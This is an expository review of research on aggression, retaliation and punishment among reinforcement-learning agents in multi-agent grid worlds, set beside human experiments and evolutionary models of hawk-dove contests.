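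Runs with the same random seed can turn out differently because small rounding differences on the graphics processors add up over the 2 million steps of a simulation. Four runs per setting are enough to make the large first drop believable, but too few to estimate the size of the second drop precisely.

Another of their experiments shows that attack rates can be a poor measure of harm. In a world of 512 × 512 squares, they compared agents that could see their surroundings with agents that could not. The sighted agents attacked on about 1.5% of steps and killed 0.75 agents per attack. The blind agents attacked on about 4.5% of steps and killed 0.38 per attack. Sighted agents attacked about a third as often, but multiplying the averages suggests that they killed only about a third fewer agents.

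Agents also held back for reasons other than avoiding damage. When newborn agents started with 1 health point instead of 5 and healed more slowly, the population attacked less. A full-strength strike kills either kind of newborn, so the change probably had little effect on what an attack could achieve. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that weak newborns have to spend their early lives looking for food.

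### When other rivals share the gain

With only two agents, the attacker gets every apple that its victim misses. In a larger group, the other agents may take most of those apples. Suppose each of 12 agents collects one apple every 20 steps, and one of them tags another, removing it for 25 steps. The victim misses 1.25 apples. If the remaining 11 agents share these equally, the attacker gains about 0.11 apples, far less than the half apple it missed while aiming.

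Biologists study the same question in animals and plants that harm their neighbors. Atwater (2023), in *Suppression force-fields and diffuse competition*, calls the gain from removing competitors the "initiator effect" and models how it spreads through a population. An attacker gains less from harming competitors when new ones quickly replace those that die, and when each individual has many neighbors. In 50 simulation runs with 10,000 sites, where organisms could not move and offspring landed at random, the ability to harm neighbors brought no detectable advantage, even though the models imposed no direct penalty for using it.

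Longer simulations, with 1,000 runs per setting, did show a small advantage to harming neighbors. Where organisms tolerated competition well, the ability to harm neighbors rose by about 1%, and only in 55% of runs. Where they tolerated it badly, it rose by 7% to 12%, in 69% to 87% of runs. When relatives lived close together, selection generally worked against harming neighbors, because the victims were often kin.

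Gathering has nearly all the conditions that make the removal gain large in Atwater's model. An agent has a single rival, nobody takes that rival's place while it is away, and scarce apples make competition severe. Gathering's results may therefore overstate how aggressive agents would become in larger groups. But the comparison is loose because Atwater's organisms can't move, learn or take anything from their victims.

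In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) tested 12 learning agents together in a game where apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. A patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. One hit with the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. As in Gathering, hits don't change anyone's score, and the attacker loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming.

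For about the first 900 episodes of training, apples were plentiful, and the agents soon stopped using the beam because it brought them nothing. Then they became so good at collecting apples that they destroyed the supply. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500, they began to tag one another when apples were very scarce, and later did so even when apples were more plentiful.

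Scarcity probably encouraged these attacks because an apple taken from a rival was harder to replace, and because agents gave up less by spending time aiming when there was little to collect. Attacks may then have spread to richer conditions because the agents had become better at aiming. The spread would also fit the extended hawk-dove game, in which holding back becomes a worse choice as more rivals attack. Perolat and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other.

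The presence of many other agents did not reduce the attacker's gain enough to prevent attacks, and another of the researchers' experiments suggests why. When only one of the 12 agents could use the beam, that agent took over a small part of the map, drove others out and collected more apples than they did. An agent that defends a patch gets most of what its victims leave behind, whereas the calculation above assumes that all agents share it.

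The violence also benefited the group. With some agents always out of play, fewer were picking apples at any moment, and the supply recovered. The total harvest rose slightly above its original level, so a designer who looked only at that measure would have judged the population a success, even though its agents were spending more and more time removed from the game. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably.

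### Combat in larger worlds

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built *Neural MMO*, a world for up to 128 learning agents in which attackers take food and water from their victims. Agents earn 1 point for every step they stay alive. They begin with 32 units each of food and water and use one unit of each per step. Every point of damage moves one unit each of food and water from the victim to the attacker.

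The strongest attack works only at close range. It does 10 points of damage, enough to kill a healthy agent, and brings the attacker supplies for 10 steps. Walking onto a square with food brings 5 units. An agent can move and attack in the same step, so attacking takes no time away from searching for food. In the extended game, this means k is close to zero, while g and d are large.

Skill at fighting did help agents survive. When Suarez and colleagues put separately trained populations together in one world with combat, those trained with combat easily outlived those trained only to find food. This is only weak evidence that yielding is hopeless, because the second group had never met an attacker and so could not have learned to escape.

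Agents that train with combat seem to learn caution. The close-range attack is so strong that whoever strikes first wins, and Suarez and colleagues report that agents learned to keep their distance. In a large world, an agent can protect itself by moving away instead of fighting, but the extended game leaves out that option. Agents also spread over more of the map when they were more crowded, but the researchers had made encounters unprofitable in those experiments. Players in human games often kill others as soon as they appear, so the designers made new agents immune to harm for their first 15 steps.

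*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) describes a later version of the world in which researchers can set the damage, accuracy and reach of each form of attack, so they could vary the harm to victims without changing the food supply. Suarez and colleagues varied neither the harm nor the food supply in their main experiments, so their results don't show whether scarcity would have made the agents more violent.

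Scarcity can also lead agents to avoid each other. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulated prey whose liking for company could evolve. More of the prey came to prefer being alone when food was scarcer, presumably because a lone forager doesn't have to share what it finds. Many populations died out, and the comparison excludes most of them, so it mainly describes those that survived.

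Agents that can't attack may still do each other more harm when a resource is scarce. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource of limited capacity. Reinforcement learning and a greater variety of models led to more overload when capacity was scarce, but reduced overload almost to zero when it was plentiful. The effect of more capable agents depended on the situation, as did the effect of network size in Gathering and Wolfpack.

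Aggression doesn't always rise with scarcity. The language-model agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) were rarely hostile, but they were most aggressive where food was plentiful. A later section covers more language-model agents, including those in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), which can attack one another or share.

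## Retaliation and punishment

An attack that benefits the attacker at first can still leave it worse off if the victim or another agent strikes back later. In the 1973 simulation, the retaliator strategy kept hawks out this way, but Maynard Smith and Price had programmed it to answer every attack. Learning agents start without such a rule, so they have to learn to retaliate, and their rivals have to learn that attacks bring retaliation.

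### What deterrence requires

Deterrence prevents an attack through the prospect of a harmful response. It works only if the rival can and will strike back, and the attacker expects it to. Any of these conditions can fail when agents learn from reward.

A rival can strike back immediately only if the hit doesn't remove it from play. In Gathering, an attacker that removes its rival is safe until the rival returns. In other games, the beam only reduces the target's reward, and the target can fire back immediately. A beam that removes agents therefore weakens deterrence as well as producing a removal gain, g.

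An agent that can retaliate may have no reason to, since retaliating takes time and doesn't undo the harm. In Gathering, retaliation is still worthwhile because removing the attacker brings the same gain as an unprovoked attack. Where the beam only imposes a penalty, retaliation benefits the victim only if the attacker then leaves it alone, and the victim has to learn to connect the end of the attacks with its own earlier shot.

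Retaliation also deters only an attacker that expects it. A person may heed a warning, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to experience retaliation first. Suppose an attack gains 5 points, retaliation takes 20 from the attacker, and holding back gains nothing. Attacking stops being worthwhile once the rival retaliates more than a quarter of the time. Suppose the rival never used to retaliate, so the agent starts out valuing an attack at 5 points, and each new result moves this estimate a tenth of the way toward the actual outcome. If every result equals the average, the agent makes the following number of attacks before its estimate falls below zero.

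| Chance of retaliation | Average result of an attack | Attacks before the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −15 | 3 |
| 90% | −13 | 4 |
| 50% | −5 | 7 |
| 30% | −1 | 18 |
| 20% | +1 | Never stops |

A retaliation rate of 30% is enough to make attacks unprofitable, but an agent needs six times as many attacks to learn this as it would if its rival always retaliated. Once it stops attacking, it learns more about attacks only when it explores at random, so it may stay deterred for a while after its rival loses the ability to retaliate.

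Delay makes retaliation less effective. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 20 points that arrives 20 steps after the attack counts as only 2.4 points, less than the 5 points gained from the attack. With a discount factor of 0.99, it counts as 16.4, so the attack is no longer worthwhile, but the agent still has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the loss.

Learning from a delayed penalty can be very hard. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents to collect 24 types of berry, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after an agent ate the berry, and cut the value of each later berry from 4 points to 1. The discount factor was 0.99, high enough for this loss to matter to the agents, but they never learned to avoid the poisonous type without help from other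 agents. A hit from a rival is easier to notice than a fall in the value of berries, but an attacker could have similar trouble learning from retaliation that came this late.

### Does aggression deter people?

People come to experiments with expectations about retaliation, so studies of humans test a more favorable case. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize ran two experiments with a version of the hawk-dove game. Two players competed for 50 points, and each could challenge or defer. If only one challenged, that player took all 50. If both deferred, each got 15. If both challenged, the winner got 50 and the loser lost 100.

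In each round, players could also pay to raise their chance of winning a fight. The researchers call this escalation, but "arming" is a clearer word because the payment only buys strength and harms nobody by itself. Arming cost 75, 25 or 10 points, depending on the group. Players saw whether their partner had challenged them the last time they met. They believed their partners were other people in the room, but a computer program simulated the partners.

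The researchers analyzed 109 students in the first experiment and 83 in the second. These are the estimated chances that a student challenged each kind of partner:

| Experiment | Cost of arming | Partner deferred last time | Partner challenged last time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 58% | 46% |
| First | 25 | 73% | 70% |
| Second | 25 | 60% | 55% |
| Second | 10 | 85% | 70% |

Benard and colleagues expected aggression to deter partners when arming was expensive and to provoke them when it was cheap. Aggression did deter partners when arming cost 75, and it had no significant effect at 25 in either experiment. Contrary to the prediction, it also deterred them at 10. Students did not challenge aggressive partners more often than deferential ones at any of these costs, so there was no sign of revenge in either experiment.

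Deterrence in this sense is the difference between how often people challenge deferential partners and how often they challenge aggressive ones, so it can grow even while everyone becomes more aggressive. When the cost of arming fell from 25 to 10, challenges to aggressive partners rose from 55% to 70%, but challenges to deferential partners rose even more. Further analysis by Benard and colleagues suggests that the gap at the lowest cost came mainly from students taking advantage of partners who seemed unlikely to resist.

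The students were also less cautious than the payoffs warranted. If both players challenged with equal strength, each could expect to lose 25 points. A student who expected a challenge therefore did best to defer, unless arming cost only 10 and the partner had not armed. When a partner had just challenged them, students still challenged that partner about half the time or more. Past aggression is thus a fairly weak deterrent even for people who understand the rules, at least when they are playing for points.

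### When dearer weapons bring more conflict

In those experiments, there were fewer challenges when arming was more expensive, much as there would be if the attacker's cost, k, were higher. But more expensive weapons can increase challenges if people also need weapons to keep the peace.

In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues had 108 students play in pairs for a resource worth 100 in each round. Both players first bought up to five units of arms. They then divided the resource in proportion to their arms if both agreed to, and otherwise fought over it, with the better-armed player more likely to win. Players who kept the peace had to pay for arms again in every round, while a fight settled the matter permanently, so those who fought paid only once.

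In one version, a fight destroyed 10 points of the resource for each unit of arms. In the other, a fight always destroyed 10 points. The table shows how often students chose to fight.

| Price per unit of arms | Damage grows with arms | Damage is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.5% | 72.4% |
| 30 | 55% | 69% |

At the lower price of arms, students fought about half as often when heavier arms made a fight more destructive. In that case, tripling the price made them fight more. Matches lasted four rounds on average, so a player who kept two units paid 80 for peace and 20 for a fight at the lower price, and 240 for peace and 60 for a fight at the higher price. The extra cost of peace rose from 60 to 180.

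Some of the increase may come from the payment rules. Smith and colleagues rounded negative earnings up to zero, which affected about 30% of cases at the higher price and may have made fighting look safer than it was. The model still shows a real danger in putting a price on weapons. A charge for using a weapon falls on attackers and on those who fire back, and a charge for keeping one also falls on agents that hold it only as a deterrent.

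### Peace after early fighting

Retaliation should matter most when the same rivals keep meeting. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Escalation and De-Escalation of Conflict*, gave two players 1,000 points each per round, which they could keep as income or spend on fighting. A player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total spent on fighting, and the winner chose how much of the loser's remaining income to take. If neither player spent anything, both kept their 1,000 points.

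All 76 participants played ten rounds against changing opponents and ten against a single opponent. Against changing opponents, they spent 52% of their points on fighting in the first round and about 72% in the tenth, and winners took 98% of what losers had left. Players who had been less likely to win than their opponent raised their spending in the next round, but those who had been more likely to win did not lower theirs.

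When players kept the same opponent, 13 of the 38 pairs reached a lasting peace. Five were peaceful from the first round, and the other eight fought at first. In all eight, peace began the round after one player had spent nothing on fighting and therefore lost. The share the winner then took seems to have mattered a great deal. Peace followed in 7 of the 16 cases where it was relatively small, but in only 1 of the 17 where it was large.

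Early fighting usually did not lead to peace. Of the 33 pairs that fought in the first round, 25 never had a peaceful round. In the other eight, peace seems to have depended on one player accepting a loss and the other declining to exploit it. Even in the peaceful pairs, spending rose again in the last round, when there was no later round in which to retaliate.

The researchers also tested retaliation by letting losers destroy their own income so the winner could not take it. This worked best when losers could see the winner's demand before deciding. Players with changing opponents then spent an average of 46% of their points on fighting, compared with 63% when losers could destroy nothing, and their average earnings rose from 37% to 47% of their starting points. When losers had to decide before seeing the demand, spending fell only to 57% and earnings did not improve. Winners have a reason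 to demand less when destruction depends on their demand, but destruction that happens regardless mostly adds to the losses.

However, destroying income did not make peace more likely in the next round when the same pairs kept meeting. Lacomba and colleagues point out that retaliation can make attacks less profitable without helping rivals stop fighting.

These losers also started every round with a fresh 1,000 points. Smith and colleagues built on an experiment by McBride and Skaperdas in which the prospect of more rounds made conflict more likely, because winning brought a lasting advantage. Repeated meetings favor restraint only if the loser comes back able to retaliate. Tagged agents come back in most grid worlds, but an attacker that can immediately tag them again may face little retaliation.

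### One beam for attack and enforcement

In most grid worlds, agents use the same beam to rob a rival, to fire back at an attacker and to punish an agent that takes too much from a shared supply. A penalty for firing the beam therefore discourages enforcement as well as aggression, and it may discourage enforcement first.

Suppose an agent strips a patch of apples bare, which reduces a group's later harvests by 20 apples, and one hit from the beam would stop it from doing so again. If the group has five members who share the loss equally, an agent that fires the beam saves itself only 4 apples. Suppose also that a robber gains 5 apples by removing a rival. If the penalty for each shot is between 4 and 5 apples, robbery still benefits the shooter but punishment does not. In a group of ten, the punisher saves only 2 apples, so any penalty between 2 and 5 has this effect. Above 5, agents stop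 both robbing and punishing, and nothing prevents them from overharvesting. The group can then end up worse off than before, as happened when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam altogether.

A beam that fines its target without removing it makes robbery less attractive, because the target stays in the game and keeps collecting apples. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used such a beam in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They tested it in Harvest, a five-agent game in which apples grow back much as they do in Perolat and colleagues' game. As with the punishment beams described earlier, a hit took 1 point, the value of one apple, from the agent that fired and 50 from its target, but a miss carried no penalty.

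Ordinary agents, which cared only about their own reward, did not learn to preserve the apples even though they could punish each other. The researchers then gave some agents a dislike of inequality by changing the reward they learned from:

learned reward = own reward − (α/4) × total lead of agents that are ahead − (β/4) × own total lead over agents that are behind

The leads come from a running total of recent rewards, and the 4 is the number of other agents. The α term resembles envy and the β term resembles guilt. With α at 5, the value that gave the best results, an agent loses 5 points of learned reward at each step while one rival is 4 points ahead. The agent therefore gains much more than it loses from a hit that takes 1 point from itself and 50 from this rival.

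One envious agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It punished overharvesters as soon as they took too much, so they did not have to learn from the collapse of the supply much later. But each hit removed points worth a combined 51 apples from the two agents, and Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost huge amounts to fines.

Envy did not help in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. An agent can learn from a fine to stop doing something harmful, but not what useful thing to do instead. Guilt worked better in this game, but only when most of the group had it. Two of the five agents then cleaned the river regularly.

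Envy can also be directed at the wrong agents, because it depends on how much an agent earns and not on how it behaves. In *Fairness over Equality* (2026), Demir, Aydın and colleagues point out that agents with different abilities or roles can earn different amounts even when they all cooperate fully. Methods based on equal rewards then penalize cooperators and can lead poorer agents to defect to close the gap. Demir and colleagues instead compare each agent's reward with the range of rewards that agent could have earned.

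### Marking offenders

Another way to discourage aggression without discouraging enforcement is to make the penalty for a shot depend on what its target has done. Köster and colleagues did this in their berry game. In some versions, eating a poisonous berry broke a rule, and the other agents saw the offender marked by a change of color. An agent that fired at another lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the agent that fired also received the target's 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark then disappeared.

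The agents learned in a consistent order. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, which only lost them points, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only later ate fewer forbidden berries. As the third premise of deterrence would suggest, the rule did not deter agents until enough of them could enforce it. After that, agents learned from being hit soon after the offense instead of from the poison's delayed effect.

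In a further version, Köster and colleagues added a rule against a harmless berry. This helped the agents avoid poison throughout training. In the middle stages, the agents also earned more total reward, even after subtracting the reward lost to the extra punishment. The researchers suggest that the second rule gave agents more chances to practice enforcement, and that this skill carried over to the rule against poison.

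Some populations with only the useful rule later went back to hitting unmarked agents, while those with both rules did not. This may be because successful deterrence leaves few offenders, so agents get less practice at telling offenders from others and become worse at it. The researchers did not test this explanation.

In all these versions, the environment decided what counted as an offense and made offenders visible. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learned for themselves what counted as an offense. Whenever one agent had the chance to zap another with a beam, every agent received a record of what the agent with the beam had seen and whether it fired. Firing counted as disapproval, and not firing counted as approval. Each agent used these records to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the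 group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The agents also had a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punished.

Patterns of punishment that arose by chance early in training grew because the agents copied one another. In two games this reduced free-riding and raised average rewards. But the method does not distinguish useful norms from harmful ones, and Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the group can settle on a norm that is worse than the alternatives.

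### Who pays to punish

Punishment that protects a whole group is itself a kind of cooperation. Only the punisher gives something up, but everyone shares the benefit, so each agent does best if another does the punishing. Researchers call this the second-order problem because it arises from trying to solve the original cooperation problem. It gets worse in larger groups, where each agent's share of the benefit is smaller.

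The experiments above solve this problem by changing what punishers receive. Envious agents gain by bringing down a rival that is ahead, Vinitsky's agents have a motive to follow the group, and in the berry game the punisher collects the fine. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, argue that assuming punishers earn a direct reward is unrealistic. They also found that such rewards can distract agents from the game. When they trained two agents in a coin-collecting game with a norm-learning method like Vinitsky's, both ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

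Their own method works in three steps:

1. Each agent trains a network to predict which action by another agent would reduce its own reward most. Actions to which the network gives a higher probability than chance count as defections.
2. The agent punishes a defection in proportion to this probability, so more harmful acts bring larger fines.
3. It keeps track of whether punishment has reduced defections. If punishment failed in 3 of the last 10 periods, for example, the agent punishes only 70% of later defections.

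This method makes an attacker pay roughly in proportion to the victim's damage, d, which it could otherwise ignore.

Tang and colleagues calculate how large a fine must be to make contributing worthwhile in a game where five agents each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool. The game triples the pool and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point and loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents fines a non-contributor δ points, contributing is better when 4δ exceeds 0.4, that is, when δ exceeds 0.1. In their experiments, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation even when punishing cost up to 1.4 points. At a fine of 0.2, cooperation failed once punishing cost 0.5 or more.

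Punishers tolerated such high costs because a fixed formula decides when and how hard they punish, and learning changes only their other actions. The method therefore shows what reliable punishment can achieve, but it does not explain why a self-interested agent would keep punishing. An agent that was free to turn the formula off could avoid the cost and let the others punish.

Tang and colleagues also used four longer games to test which parts of the method matter. The table gives the group's total reward, averaged over five runs.

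| Game | Full method | Untrained judgment of defection | No reduction when punishment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting coins | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Clearing snow | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Hunting stags | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Nearly all of the method's benefit came from punishing the right actions. Reducing ineffective punishment hardly mattered when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting, but it did reduce agents' losses against opponents programmed to always defect. The other methods in the comparison gave agents a punishment beam as one more action they could learn to use, but Tang and colleagues report that those agents mostly failed to learn to punish effectively.

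The network flags whatever hurts the agent that trained it, which may include fair competition. An outsider might judge better than a victim. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), populations cooperated more when third parties punished than when victims did. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated most and reached that level fastest, while punishment by victims alone produced the highest total reward.

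Groups can also hand punishment to an authority. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents agreed on through discussion with rules that came from an evolutionary search. In 30 discussion runs across three environments, the agents often proposed penalties but always left enforcement to an overseer or the simulation. They never proposed that an agent give up its own reward to punish another, although one game let them spend 1 token to take 3 from an offender. An authority spares individual agents from giving up reward to punish, but someone still has to fund it and decide what it may do. A later section covers penalties that agents negotiate.

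### When punishment starts a feud

A punished agent may treat the punishment as a fresh attack and retaliate. Benard and colleagues retell a case from Corsica in the 1850s, in which a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then with a knife. The larger man disarmed him both times. The smaller man then borrowed a rifle and came back to kill him. Lacomba and colleagues cite cattle raids in South Sudan that were part of a decades-long cycle of revenge. In one raid in 2011, members of the Murle community killed 600 people from the Lou Nuer community, and an estimated 400 Murle died.

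Reliable retaliation deters attacks but makes accidental hits more damaging. If two agents answer each hit with probability r and one hits the other by accident, the expected number of hits, including the first, is 1/(1 − r). An accident leads to two hits on average if they retaliate half the time and ten if they retaliate 90% of the time. If they always retaliate, the exchange never ends. In the earlier example, retaliating half the time was enough to deter attacks, though a rival took seven attacks to learn this instead of three. With the beam from Harvest, ten hits would destroy 510 points, so a designer who makes retaliation more certain also needs to make accidental hits rare.

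Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents that punish have a reason to avoid hitting one another because the target might retaliate. This prevents some feuds, but it may also let an agent that can hit back hard escape punishment when it overharvests.

An agent also can't tell from a single hit why it was hit. Vinitsky and colleagues note that human drivers usually understand why another driver honks because they share knowledge of what honking means. An agent that loses 50 points may have taken too many apples, stood in a robber's way or been hit by mistake, and it can learn the difference only by comparing many hits. In experiments with people, *Punish and Voice* found that punishment improved cooperation when it came with a message about the norm.

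*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that people also follow rules about how to punish, and that these rules vary greatly between societies. Such rules could limit feuds by establishing who may punish whom and how severely. In most of the grid worlds described here, nothing marks a hit as a justified punishment, so an agent that has been punished has the same reason to fire back as one that has been robbed.

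## How learning departs from natural selection

Evolutionary models predict where selection will take a population, but agents that learn may end up somewhere else. C. B. Harley concluded in 1981 that an evolutionarily stable learning rule must lead animals to the evolutionarily stable strategy of the game they are playing. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) argue that he overlooked an important effect of learning in small groups, where each animal's behavior is part of what the others learn from. An animal can therefore do better later by changing what its rivals learn now.

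### Learners split into roles

McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, simulated 15,000 animals that repeatedly played the hawk-dove game in groups of ten. Each animal tracked its average reward from playing hawk and its average reward from playing dove. It usually chose the action with the higher average and occasionally tried the other. The injury cost was twice the value of the resource, so the theory predicts that animals will play hawk half the time.

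In almost every group, close to half of all moves were hawk, but few animals mixed the two actions evenly. About half the animals played hawk most of the time, and the rest mostly played dove.

Hawks also did better than doves. Suppose V = 10 and C = 20, and a group has five hawks and five doves. Each hawk faces four hawks and five doves, so it averages 3.3 points per contest. Each dove faces five hawks and four doves and averages 2.2. A dove still has no reason to switch, because it would average only 1.7 as a hawk. The gap between hawks and doves arises only because no animal can be its own opponent, and it disappears in a large population.

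Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2022) found a similar split in groups of 99 learners in *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks*. The animals did not differ in strength or in how they learned, so chance decided which became hawks. Roles formed faster when each animal interacted with only a few neighbors and when the animals learned quickly.

Two separate populations of learners that play each other can settle on the same mixture of hawks and doves, although standard models predict that one will end up all hawks and the other all doves. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) shows that this can happen when agents revise their choices after seeing only a few past interactions. *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (2025) reports that it often happens when agents choose based on their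 payoffs in a few trials.

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played close to the predicted mixture when they all belonged to one pool of opponents. When the same people were divided into two pools that played each other, they moved toward unequal roles. The costs of fighting were the same in both arrangements, so costs alone do not determine whether unequal roles appear.

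### The advantage of never yielding

McNamara and colleagues use a five-player game to show how one animal can exploit the others' learning. In each round, every player chooses one of two actions and earns 1 point for each other player who chose the opposite action. If all five choose at random, each earns an average of 2 points per round.

Now suppose that one player always chooses the second action while the other four learn. Let p be the probability that a learner chooses the second action. A learner that chooses the first action earns 3p + 1 points on average, from the other three learners and the stubborn player. If it chooses the second, it earns 3(1 − p). The learners adjust until both actions bring the same reward:

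3p + 1 = 3(1 − p)

This gives p = 1/3, so two thirds of the four learners are on the side opposite the stubborn player, who earns 8/3 points, compared with 2 before. The learners still earn 2 each. If they could not learn and kept choosing at random, the stubborn player would also earn only 2.

In this game it doesn't matter which action the stubborn player picks. In the hawk-dove game it does. The same calculation with V = 10 and C = 20 gives these results for a group in which one animal always plays hawk:

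| Group size | How often learners play hawk | Stubborn hawk's payoff per contest | Each learner's payoff per contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 44% | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 49% | 2.7 | 2.5 |

An animal that always plays hawk makes playing hawk less rewarding for the others, so they learn to do it less and the constant hawk meets more doves. In a group of five, this doubles its payoff. An animal that always plays dove has the opposite effect. The other four learn to play hawk 67% of the time, and the dove averages only 1.7 points. In a group of 50, one animal is too small a part of the others' experience to influence them much.

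The stubborn hawk never responds to its own losses. It needs no plan to intimidate anyone, and the learners don't have to recognize it. McNamara and colleagues add that extreme behavior has a further advantage when time is short, because it makes others learn faster.

Software agents could face the same problem. If a designer stops training one agent while it is aggressive but keeps training the others, the others may learn to give way to it even though all the agents have the same weapons.

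### Selection for overvaluing the prize

Because stubbornness is an advantage, selection should change how learners value the results of fighting. The 2021 simulations tested this by letting animals inherit a number that multiplied the value they placed on the resource, while they still accurately valued the injury from losing a fight. An animal with a multiplier of 1 valued both correctly, and one with a higher multiplier overvalued the resource relative to the injury.

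In small groups, this number evolved to well above 1. The animals then played hawk more often, and their average reproductive success fell. Most would have earned slightly more per contest by playing dove, but an animal that switched would have taught the others to play hawk more. In groups of 50 the bias almost disappeared.

In the 2024 simulations, selection on this kind of bias in the hawk-dove game could also favor variety. Once a population had reached a stable level of bias, animals with more or less of it did very slightly better than those at that level.

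Learning had a clearer effect on fighting ability. McNamara and colleagues assumed that being a good fighter was a disadvantage outside contests. Without learning, the population settled at one level of ability that no mutant could improve on, but learning allowed worse fighters to invade, especially if they also started out inclined to play dove. The population that evolved with learning included a distinct group of very poor fighters that quickly learned not to play hawk.

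A trained agent's reward usually comes from its designer, so the agent would not develop this bias unless training also selected among different reward functions. If a designer selected reward functions by how well each agent scored in a small group, this could produce agents that underrate the cost of fighting.

### Settling rank in the first fight

The animals in these models cannot tell one opponent from another. Those in Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, can, and they also differ in strength. They learn by a form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic learning, which has two parts. The critic estimates how much reward to expect from a round, and the actor holds a preference for each action. After every round, both change according to the same surprise:

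surprise = reward received − reward expected

If a round goes better than expected, the critic raises its estimate and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. The reverse happens if the round goes worse. Q-learning instead estimates the reward from each action separately. In the network simulations, actor-critic learners developed such strong preferences for one action that they almost stopped trying the other, and their roles became nearly permanent. Leimar and colleagues caution that real animals seem to relearn faster than these learners do.

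Leimar and Bshary simulated groups of eight animals, in which each pair could have up to ten contests in a season. In each round, each animal either acts aggressively or submits, and they fight if both are aggressive. Equally strong rivals each take 1 point of damage per round of fighting. If one is stronger by one standard deviation, it takes about 0.6 points and its rival about 1.6.

Damage makes an animal a worse fighter for the rest of the season and raises its risk of dying before breeding. With the numbers Leimar and Bshary used, 25 points of damage lower fighting ability by a full standard deviation but add only about 1% to the risk of death. A losing animal therefore becomes weaker long before it is in much danger of dying, and a weaker animal takes damage faster.

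The great majority of pairs settled dominance in their first contest, so most of the damage came early in the season. In some later contests, one animal was aggressive and the other submitted without a fight. Stronger animals usually ranked higher. The correlation between rank and fighting ability was 0.85 to 0.89 in most versions of the model, and 0.75 to 0.80 when all the contested offspring went to the top-ranked animal.

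The costs of fighting were higher when more of the group's reproduction depended on rank, and when the top ranks got a larger share of it. Middle-ranked animals tended to fight the most, although those at the bottom often took the most damage. The exception was when only the top rank gained from winning and animals could still breed without fighting for it. Low-ranked animals then gave up early, because they had learned from a few defeats to submit to new opponents too.

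When Leimar and Bshary removed both costs, the animals never stopped fighting, no hierarchy formed, and strong animals had no more offspring than weak ones. In another test, they removed the loss of fighting ability and made damage five times as likely to kill. The animals fought more overall, and many more died. Leimar and Bshary suggest that real contests for rank kill fairly few animals partly because losers weaken and have a reason to stop.

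### Costs that come too late to learn from

An animal that dies of its wounds can't learn from its mistake. In the model, animals learn from a penalty in each round of fighting, which they weigh against an inherited reward for aggression. Selection sets the size of that reward over many generations, so the reward can reflect harms that no individual learns about in time.

This happens in a second model, from *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022). The model adds a third cost, which is that damage makes an animal a worse parent later. When animals competed with the whole population for reproductive success, the inherited reward for aggression evolved to 0.57 with this cost and 0.82 without it. When they competed only within their own group, the reward was almost the same with the cost (0.94) as without it (0.95).

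There was about ten times less fighting with both the parenting cost and population-wide competition than with neither. The comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the cost.

A software agent usually has no inherited reward that selection has adjusted in this way. Like Köster and colleagues' berry collectors, it may never learn to connect a delayed penalty with the act that caused it. A designer who wants a delayed injury to deter attacks may therefore have to penalize the attack immediately.

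### Fights as a source of information

Learning can also harm the learner, because an animal may have to fight to find out whether fighting is worthwhile. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, simulated pairs of animals that met for 1,000 rounds. The prize was worth 1 in each round. A fight subtracted 0.1 from the winner's payoff and 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2 from the loser's. Each animal knew these values but not its chance of beating its rival, which it could learn about only by fighting.

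The animals updated their estimates with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Here it amounts to counting:

estimated chance of winning = (a + wins) ÷ (a + b + wins + losses)

The numbers a and b work like imaginary wins and losses from before the first fight. An animal that starts with one of each estimates its chance of winning at 50%.

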